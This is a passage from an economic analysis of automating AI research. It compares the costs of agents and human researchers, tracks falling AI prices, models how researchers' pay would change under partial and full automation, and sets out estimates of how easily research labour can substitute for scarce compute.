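A tenfold change in the estimated human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The agents' measured speed-ups don't depend on this estimate, so they are more reliable, but the contest could not have used all of them. The contest's maintainer, who reviewed the changes for METR, would have accepted about 60 per cent of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent of that from GPT-5.5. He rejected changes that worked only because they were tuned to the exact target score, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR estimates that people would have produced the usable part of Opus 4.8's speed-up for about $2,250 and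 that of GPT-5.5's for about $1,250. All the human work on the contest since 2024 comes to about $250,000.

METR's explanation for the flattening curves is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, more money or a second run brings little. The starting point may have put the agents at a disadvantage, since other AI systems had already contributed some of the earlier records. METR also says its set-up encouraged wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. Additional experiments don't reliably help. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained models with up to 1,000 chip-hours each, and people did not give higher ratings to the models from agents that used more chip-hours. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000.

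METR measured agents working alone, although laboratories mostly use them alongside people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study also left out newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For such models, the expenditure horizon may not exist on some tasks. METR expects the measure to stop working once agents' returns diminish no faster than people's, because the two curves will then never cross.

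*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to that situation in October. It compared models with 24 experts on eight AI research problems. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran all the code. Each problem had a budget of 40 hours on one H100. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' best scores 2.3 times as fast in chip time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and did not ask the models to find a problem worth solving. Machine judgement can therefore be much cheaper than an expert's on problems of this kind.

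### Whether the price of a finished task is falling

The price of a million tokens from a model of GPT-3.5's ability fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But a task becomes cheaper only if agents don't use correspondingly more tokens to complete it.

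Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by collecting the cost of running whole benchmarks. They found that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests fell five- to tenfold a year. But they also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, so the best scores could be getting more expensive even as earlier ones get cheaper to match.

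A later study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman at Epoch AI found an even faster fall. They estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The fall averages 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reaches a given level, and slows to 32 per cent a quarter after two years. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 could reach a set score on a test of doctoral-level science questions for $0.30 a question in early 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna could reach it less than 18 months later for $0.0004. Emberson and Roodman count the tokens that each model uses, but they assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model, and developers may have trained some models specifically for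 the tests.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked prices across the market and found a much slower fall. He estimated each model's ability from benchmark scores, then calculated how the price of a token had changed for models of equal ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent. Sellers barely changed the prices of existing models. The fall came entirely from better models that entered at similar prices. There was no further fall between January and July 2026.

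Zhu's data are not enough to determine whether the price of a finished task fell. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His estimates show the price of a task rising or falling depending on the method, and none rules out the opposite. The first version of his paper, in August 2026, included a result for the price per task, but he withdrew it in the November revision. The paper also does not contradict Emberson and Roodman, because its task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some level of performance in their study.

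These studies hold the difficulty of the work constant, but laboratories keep giving their agents harder work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what an hour of such work costs. He started from METR's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Using a METR chart of performance against spending, he divided the cost of an attempt by the hours a person would need for the same task.

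On this chart, a human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, the AI models cost between $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 and $40 for o3. Near the limits of their ability, they cost far more. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5 rose from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour ones. On 90-minute tasks, the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour. Since half of those attempts fail, an hour of successful work comes to $700, not counting the cost of checking it.

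Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as agents take on longer tasks, and that new abilities will therefore be too expensive to use widely at first. He compared only a few models and did not plot their hourly costs against their release dates. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were provisional, and the true costs may have been several times lower.

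The price of a given task can fall while the price of the hardest task that agents can do rises, so a laboratory's savings depend on how long it has to wait for the hardest tasks to get cheaper. o3's $700 on its longest tasks would have to fall almost sixfold to match the human engineer's price. This would take about eight months at Emberson and Roodman's rate and about 13 months at the slow end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. At Zhu's rate it would take about three and a half years, if the number of tokens per task stayed the same. A wait of eight months would hardly affect a laboratory's plans, but over three and a half years it would keep hiring people for work that its agents could already do.

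### Carl Shulman's comparison of chips and wages

Token prices include any profit the developer makes, whereas the researcher Carl Shulman starts from the cost of the chip. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 podcast interview, he suggests that an H100 chip costing tens of thousands of dollars may perform about as much calculation as a human brain. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. At $100 an hour, a worker would earn the price of a $30,000 chip in 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work.

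The chip can run for all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, that much skilled work would cost $876,000, about 29 times the price of the chip. Even if the chip lasted only a year, it would cost $3.42 per hour of use, plus electricity and the rest of the data centre. Without those extras, a laboratory could replace each hour of a person's work with an hour on up to 29 chips and still pay no more than $100. 80,000 Hours suggests that if a single chip could do one person's work, the number of outstanding AI researchers could quickly go from 10,000 to 10 million or more.

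Shulman's comparison describes future software that uses a brain's worth of calculation as well as a skilled person does. He does not claim that the models of 2024 could do this. The cost of current models' work gives an estimate of how close they come. At a rental price of $2 a chip-hour, the $0.40 to $40 an hour in Ord's data would pay for 0.2 to 20 chip-hours per hour of human work. The $700 for successful work by o3 at its limit would pay for 350. These figures overstate the chip time used, because token prices include a profit. If o3's revenue was seven times its running cost, roughly Anthropic's ratio in early 2026, the 350 chip-hours would fall to about 50.

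Newer models do better on well-defined problems. If the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison cost $120 an hour, Opus 5.5 did the equivalent of an hour of their work for about $4, or two chip-hours. Two chip-hours is close to Shulman's assumption and far below the limit of 29, although this figure leaves out the agent that wrote the code.

The assumption did not hold in the NanoGPT contest. The usable speed-up from Opus 4.8 was equivalent to about 14 hours of human work. If the model spent its full $10,000 and 70 to 90 per cent went on experiments, the remaining $1,000 to $3,000 would pay for 35 to 100 chip-hours per human hour. The figure would have been lower if the model had stopped earlier. No number of chips is enough for tasks that a model cannot do at all, such as some choices about what to research next.

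Machine research also gets cheaper relative to human research as chips improve. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as well. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

If a chip that rents for $2 or $3 an hour could do $100 worth of work in that time, laboratories would compete for every chip available, and rents would rise towards the value of the work until manufacturers could supply many more chips. An hour of machine research could then cost nearly as much as an hour of human research, with most of the money going to the chips' owners.

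## What happens to researchers' pay as their work is automated

Competition for chips would also support human researchers' pay, because a person who does work that a machine could do frees chips for other uses. But pay may rise a long way before this effect matters, while machines can do most of a project and people must do the rest.

### While people do only part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 90 hours of coding, running experiments and writing up, and 10 hours of judging what to test and what the results mean. It also uses $10,000 of compute for experiments. If the finished project is worth $30,000 to the laboratory, the laboratory can pay up to $20,000 for the 100 hours of labour, or $200 an hour.

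Now suppose machines can do the 90 hours of work for $2 an hour but can't do the ten hours that require judgement. The machines' work costs $180, which leaves $19,820 for the researcher's ten hours, so the laboratory could pay her up to $1,982 an hour. Her judgement is no better than before, but a project now takes only ten hours of her time.

How much of the increase she gets depends on what else is scarce. She can now work on ten projects in the time one used to take, so the laboratory needs ten times as much experiment compute to keep her busy. If it has only enough chips for the old number of projects, it needs a tenth of the researchers' hours, and pay may fall as researchers compete for the work. The extra projects may also be less valuable. If running ten times as many projects lowered the value of each to $15,000, the laboratory could pay at most $482 an hour.

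Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has worked out a more general version. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that complement one another. Machines do a fraction γ of them and people do the rest. C is the machines' cost advantage, meaning how many times as much work a dollar buys from a machine as from a person. People's share of research spending is then:

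1 / (1 + (γ / (1 − γ)) × C^(θ/(1 − θ)))

The number θ is below zero, and the further below it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. In several of his examples Jones sets it at −1, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. If machines do 90 per cent of the tasks, the shares are:

| Machines' cost advantage | People's share of research spending |
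|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10% |
| 9 | 25% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 92% |

The share of spending that goes to people rises because the laboratory soon has all the cheap machine work it can use, and spends its savings on the tasks that only people can do. Jones takes wages as given, so in his model the savings pay for more staff. If a laboratory could not find more staff, it would use the savings to outbid its rivals for researchers, and pay would rise.

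Wages can therefore matter more as automation advances, as long as people still do some of the tasks. If machines did 90 per cent of the tasks at almost no cost, nearly the whole budget would go to the people doing the other 10 per cent, and doubling their wages would roughly halve the progress each dollar bought.

The remaining human tasks also limit how fast research can go. Jones starts from a budget that spends a third on machines and other non-labour inputs. If these became infinitely productive at what they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would go 4 times as fast, and if they took over nine-tenths, 225 times as fast.

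These limits are too high for AI research, because better agents do not make experiments free. Jones also considers a case in which AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, and equipment, materials and buildings account for the rest. The limit then falls from 2.25 to 1.44. In an AI laboratory, the main input of this kind would be chips for experiments, and some of the money saved on coding would be spent on chips instead of people.

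### Once machines can do all of it

Suppose a new model can also supply the judgement in the 100-hour project, using 50 chip-hours for each hour a person would take. At $2 a chip-hour, this costs $100, so the most the laboratory will pay a researcher for an hour of equally good judgement falls from $1,982 to $100, even though she is as good at her job as before.

The economist Robin Hanson described this rise and fall in *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001). He ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then move up the ranking as they get cheaper. At first they make the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise with the economy. Once computers do most jobs, wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If prices halve every two years, a wage of $1,000 an hour falls to about $31 in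 ten years.

The change can be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in a job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. Wages can keep rising if customers especially value human service, but this is unlikely to help researchers, since few buyers of an AI model care whether a person worked out how to train it.

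Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks where wages would settle. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. For any kind of work:

work done = L + Q / α

L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is very large, people may keep doing the work even though a machine could do it, because the compute is worth more for other tasks.

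Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. His possible examples include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. In the long run, compute is used for all kinds of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside the machines. If one kind were done only by people, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, until using compute for it became profitable.

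Wages in bottleneck work then depend on how much compute a worker saves. If an hour of her work would otherwise take α chip-hours, and each chip-hour would produce A dollars of output in its next best use, her hour is worth A × α dollars, and competition between employers brings her wage to that amount. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise employers would automate the work.

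Wages in this model stay above zero but stop growing, while output grows with the supply of compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. When Restrepo adds scientific work and the technology it produces, each chip-hour becomes more productive over time. His equations then imply that production workers' wages also rise, though more slowly than output.

Wages keep falling in Hanson's model because he assumes diminishing returns to labour, computers and other capital combined. Investors add machines until an extra one earns only enough to cover its cost, which keeps falling. In Restrepo's basic model, doubling compute and labour doubles output, so an extra chip-hour keeps its value however many there are. The models differ on whether something else, such as land or energy, eventually runs short.

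Restrepo also shows that pay can fall suddenly or gradually. If chips are scarce, employers automate a task only when the compute costs no more than the worker, so her wage does not drop suddenly when they do. If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, employers switch as soon as the software works. A researcher who did the last task machines couldn't do then suddenly loses the extra pay she earned because her work was scarce, as in the fall from $1,982 to $100.

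### How scarce chips keep pay up

After full automation, a researcher's pay would depend on how many chip-hours she saves and what they are worth. Jaffe and Sherburn's well-defined problems took about two chip-hours for each hour of an expert's work, while the NanoGPT contest took roughly 35 to 100. A chip-hour might rent for $2, but its opportunity cost at a laboratory that is short of chips is up to about $14, based on Anthropic's ratio of revenue to serving costs in early 2026.

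| Chip-hours that replace one hour of human work | Highest pay at $2 a chip-hour | Highest pay at $14 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 | $28 |
| 50 | $100 | $700 |
| 100 | $200 | $1,400 |

Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) reports that pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary averages around $1,340 an hour in salary and shares. A laboratory that had automated all its research could still have reason to pay people that much if chips were scarce and models used them inefficiently. If chips were cheap and models used them efficiently, it would pay people less than the US minimum wage.

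Estimates based on the brain are just as uncertain. Restrepo cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain. An H100 performs roughly 10^15, so matching one person would take 10 to 1,000 chips, whereas Shulman assumes about one. At $2 a chip-hour, Restrepo's 10 to 1,000 chips would cost $20 to $2,000 an hour.

While machines do only part of the work, a shortage of chips can push researchers' pay down by limiting the number of projects that need human judgement. Once machines can do all the work, the same shortage keeps pay up, because it raises the value of the chip-hours a machine would need for a task, which is the most a laboratory would pay a person to do it. Pay would then fall as models became more efficient and chips more plentiful. If the chip-hours needed for a task and the value of a chip-hour both halved, the most a laboratory would pay would fall by three-quarters.

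### Why a few people can earn so much

A researcher who makes $100 million of compute 5 per cent more productive adds $5 million of value, because the laboratory would otherwise have to buy that much more compute to get the same results. With $1 billion of compute, the same improvement is worth $50 million. A researcher's value therefore grows with the laboratory's compute budget, even if her skill doesn't change.

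Such pay can still be a small part of total costs. If a laboratory had one such researcher for every $100 million it spent on compute and paid each of them the full $5 million, their pay would be just under 5 per cent of the combined cost.

She can get the full amount only if other laboratories would gain as much from hiring her and nobody else could do the job. Suppose another researcher who earns $500,000 could make the compute 4 per cent more productive. Hiring her instead would then add only another $1 million, so the laboratory should offer her no more than $1.5 million.

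*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026) describes recruiters in China using a similar calculation. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, and one person's improvement to the method may save compute worth many times an ordinary salary. The article calls very high pay a "bottleneck premium", which employers base on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. The premium comes with the position, so it disappears when the bottleneck moves elsewhere, even if the person stays.

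### Pay offers since 2025

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began personally recruiting researchers for a new laboratory. Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and annual pay above that. Meta called this an exaggeration, and Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving such a bonus. *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* reports that Meta also offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI model team, more than $200 million over several years.

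If Pang's package covered four years, it was worth about $50 million a year. That is 5 per cent of $1 billion of compute, or about 0.4 per cent of the $12 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute for research and its own use in early 2026. At that scale, he would need to make only a small improvement to justify the offer. Few people have the experience to make one; a recruiter quoted in the same article estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world have the skills to develop and deploy a large foundation model.

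Automation can hardly explain these offers, because Claude still led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026. Large compute budgets and a shortage of experienced people are enough to explain them.

Pay has continued to rise since then. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* cites accounts showing that the 110 staff of OpenAI's British subsidiary received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in 2025. With benefits, the average was about £2.3 million, up 109 per cent from 2024. This average includes sales and government-affairs staff, though the best packages go to researchers. Most of the pay was in shares, whose recorded cost depends on OpenAI's valuation, so the increase may overstate how much more the company had to offer to recruit someone.

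In China, pay rose at every level. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes an employee at a large company as saying that ordinary model researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns on core projects can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while two years earlier they averaged about 10,000 yuan a month. These figures come from recruiters and staff rather than audited accounts.

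The rise in interns' pay fits poorly with the idea that automation is making senior judgement more valuable, since interns presumably do more of the routine work that agents can take over. Laboratories may be paying interns more to secure future senior researchers, or because they have more money. Tencent began recruiting aggressively, and several Chinese model developers raised large sums from investors.

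High pay has not always produced a larger research staff. 宁明亮 cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent over a similar period. Their median tenure was only 0.8 years, partly because many had just arrived.

The article also links high pay to employers' available cash. The four largest cloud companies plan more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, and Amazon's spending is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in. If investors forced these companies to cut back, each researcher would have less compute to improve, so she would be worth less to her employer even without further automation. Pay so far is what one would expect while machines do only part of the work, but growing budgets alone could explain it.

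### Would comparative advantage protect pay?

Some economists think people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished with clarifications in 2026) bases this argument on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than someone else would.

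Smith imagines an amount of compute that can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI's appointment is worth five times as much, but providing it means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor. A senior researcher could likewise keep some of her work if the chips that could replace her were more valuable on another project.

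Smith argues that cheaper compute would not remove this advantage, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, which would raise the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips.

Barnett (2025) replies in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage shows only that people can gain from working and trading, not that their work will pay well. Suppose an hour of a researcher's work saves 50 chip-hours. If a chip-hour is worth $14, a laboratory can pay her up to $700 for that hour. If chips become so plentiful that a chip-hour is worth 10 cents, it can pay her at most $5, even though she still has a comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far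 smaller numbers than before the car.

Restrepo reaches the same conclusion from the theory of trade. When a small country trades with a very large one, the large country may produce both of the goods they trade, and its costs then determine the goods' relative prices. People would be the small country and AI the large one, so the cost of doing work with compute would determine what people could charge for the same work.

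Barnett's case for a fall in wages rests on a standard equation for output, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where A is technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

In an example where a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, wages fall to about 40 per cent of their former level if AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to their former level. But if land is a third input that nobody can expand, b might be only 0.3, and wages would stay about 21 per cent lower even after capital had grown tenfold. Better technology could outweigh this loss, and Barnett thinks it plausibly will for many years. He expects progress to slow eventually, and guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years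 and a two in three chance within a century.

In Restrepo's basic model, by contrast, total wages cannot end up below their old level, because some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. He accepts that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce inputs. Smith makes a similar concession about energy, which both people and data centres need, and suggests legal limits on data centres to protect people's supply.

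Wages could also stay high if people and machines remained imperfect substitutes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives an example in which machines can produce without any workers, but a worker adds more output when there are more machines. For this to hold in research, human judgement would have to contribute something that extra machine judgement could not.

A researcher can also leave for another job, so a laboratory has to match the pay she could get elsewhere. If that pay is $100 an hour and an hour of her work saves only $28 of compute, the laboratory will use the machine and she will take the other job. She may still find useful work through comparative advantage, but it need not be in AI research, and a change in her wage would no longer affect the cost of the research.

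## How far more research labour can make up for scarce compute

When machines can do research for a few dollars an hour, a laboratory can have ten or a hundred times as much research labour without hiring anyone, but it still has to test ideas on the chips it has. The extra labour will speed up research a great deal if careful thinking can replace most experiments. If every worthwhile idea needs a large trial run, most of that labour will be idle until chips are free. Economists describe the possibilities between these extremes with a formula, and much of the disagreement about the future pace of AI research is about one number in it, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

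### The substitution formula

R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, which stands for the pace of progress. E is experiment compute, and L is research labour. All three are multiples of today's level, so each equals one now. The weight a, between zero and one, is the importance of compute in today's mix. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At its maximum of one, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and lower values make replacement harder.

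The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ). It stays the same whatever the mix of inputs, so economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. The formula also has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the research effort.

Suppose compute stays at today's level while research labour grows 100-fold, and the two have equal weight. If labour substitutes easily for compute, with ρ at 0.5, then 100^0.5 is 10, so research effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)^2, or about 30 times today's.

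At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches zero, research effort approaches E^a × L^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas function. With a = 0.5 and E held fixed, 100 times the labour gives 100^0.5, or 10, times the research effort. Each doubling of labour multiplies research effort by about 1.41, however much labour there already is.

If research labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed, and the two are complements with ρ at −0.2, research effort rises to about 6 times today's level. The calculation is (0.5 + 0.5 × 100^−0.2)^−5, where 100^−0.2 is about 0.4.

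| Research labour, compared with today | Easy substitution (ρ = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | Complements (ρ = −0.2) | Stronger complements (ρ = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 250,500 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

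The ceilings in the last row appear whenever ρ is negative. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so only the compute term is left and research effort approaches a^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^−5, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast as today. Tom Davidson uses this example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI progress could speed up without more chips.

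The ceiling depends on the weights as well as on ρ. At today's mix, a is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, so it should equal compute's share of costs if the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix. Four ways of counting OpenAI's 2024 budget put that share between 36 and 84 per cent. With ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling would be about 157 if the share were 36 per cent and 2.4 if it were 84 per cent. The most complete count puts compute at about two-thirds of costs, which gives a ceiling of about 7, so equal weights are a fairly generous assumption about what labour can do.

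### Epoch AI's argument from other industries

Many AI researchers expect compute to be a bottleneck because their field depends so much on trial and error. They seldom know whether a change will help until they have trained a model with it. Better planning can eliminate wasted experiments, but once those are gone, further progress requires more experiments. If the easy discoveries come first, each later one will take more experiments, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips will slow down no matter how many researchers it has.

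Epoch AI made this argument in terms of the formula. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where labour and equipment are commonly complements. It cited a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. As quoted by Forethought, Epoch AI concluded that with complements this strong, an acceleration driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency rose tenfold.

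Davidson's reconstruction gives a similar result. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. The argument has some force, because economists find this pattern across industries and there is no obvious reason why research would be an exception.

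Davidson's main doubt is whether these estimates hold far outside the data behind them. In that data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Doubling labour gives a gain of between 1.38 and 1.46, depending on the column of the table, while multiplying it by a thousand gives a gain of between 5 and 266. Data from factories that changed their workforce by a factor of two therefore can't show which column is right, and the true relation may not follow the formula at all over so large a range.

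Extra labour can make up for more of a shortage over a longer period. When a factory gets more workers, its output next year depends on the machines it has now, but over decades its owners can reorganise production around plentiful labour. The economist Chad Jones has suggested this as a reason why ρ is close to zero in the long run. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They might be able to plan that quickly, but they would still need experiments to find out whether the new methods worked.

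The industrial estimates also concern more workers of the same kind, while AI systems doing research may become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times. That is already about the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, although eight people's guesses are weak evidence.

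Davidson then works backwards, from the ceilings he finds plausible to a value for ρ. After discussing with researchers what they could do with unlimited help, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The researchers could run smaller trials, stop failing experiments early and improve every piece of code. Most of these options have no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on his judgement about the ceiling rather than on independent evidence, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

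He adds that different kinds of AI research need different amounts of compute. If large training experiments become the bottleneck, researchers can work on better training data or on the software that lets a finished model use tools. The formula describes a single process in which every input is necessary, but a laboratory can switch to whichever process benefits most from cheap labour.

Davidson says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but this overstates their similarity. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0, a threefold difference that a laboratory would notice. He is right that both are large accelerations and that the gap becomes much wider later.

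Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the argument on historical grounds. He roughly estimated that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years to 2025, while labour at the frontier grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two had started with equal weight and ρ had stayed at −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that one per cent more chips would add only about 0.02 per cent to research effort. Laboratories would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on chips for so small a gain.

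Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that ρ is below −0.2 when E means total compute. But he pointed out that the objection is weaker if E means the number of experiments a laboratory can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so that number may not have risen at all.

### What laboratories bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution for AI laboratories directly, and they tried both meanings of E. Their method relies on prices. A laboratory that chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute will follow this rule, in which w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution:

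ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + a constant

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, the laboratory will buy 10^σ times as much compute per researcher. That means 100 times as much if σ is 2, about three times if it is 0.5, and no more if it is zero. An outsider can estimate σ from how laboratories changed their mix of researchers and compute as chips became cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu followed DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the cloud rental rate of the chips each company was probably using by the number of operations those chips perform. They compared each company with itself over time, so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the result. They also assumed that AI had done none of the research labour, which is reasonable until 2023 and borderline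 for 2024.

Over these years the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this suggests that compute can easily replace labour.

But the models they were trying to improve also grew. If a method has to work in a model that takes 100 times as much compute to train, researchers may need to test it in experiments 100 times as large. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a version in which E is the number of experiments at frontier scale, meaning the size of the largest models of the day. They calculated E by dividing research compute by training compute, with a fixed allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments.

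The same purchases can support opposite answers. Suppose, for example, that wages stay level, the price of an operation falls tenfold, and a laboratory buys 100 times as much research compute per researcher while its largest training run also grows 100-fold.

- Counted as total compute, the input became ten times cheaper and the laboratory bought 100 times as much of it per researcher, so σ is 2.
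- Counted as frontier-scale experiments, each one needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs the same number per researcher. It didn't cut back when the price rose, so σ is zero.

The real data gave a similar split:

| | Total research compute | Experiments at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity of substitution | 2.58 | −0.10 |
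| Standard error, grouped by company | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error, allowing for errors in the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Approximate 95% range, from the larger error | 1.3 to 3.9 | −0.9 to 0.7 |

The model does not allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The estimate of 2.58 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which puts no ceiling on what labour can achieve. The two estimates differ because they count different things. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since neither estimate's range includes one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

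Whitfill and Wu give a reason for preferring each version. The data for total compute are better. But if total compute were the right measure, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so moved it from 2.58 to −0.10. That is evidence that the size of the frontier matters in some way, though adding a control can also make a flawed model worse.

The version with frontier-scale experiments also has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu used OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute throughout, so dividing research compute by training compute gives the same number of frontier-scale experiments for every company and year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The data also include only 27 observations from four companies, and standard errors grouped by so few companies tend to be too small. Laboratories that compete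 for the same staff and chips may push up the prices that are supposed to explain their choices. Both results persisted in every alternative calculation they tried, but those calculations used much of the same data.

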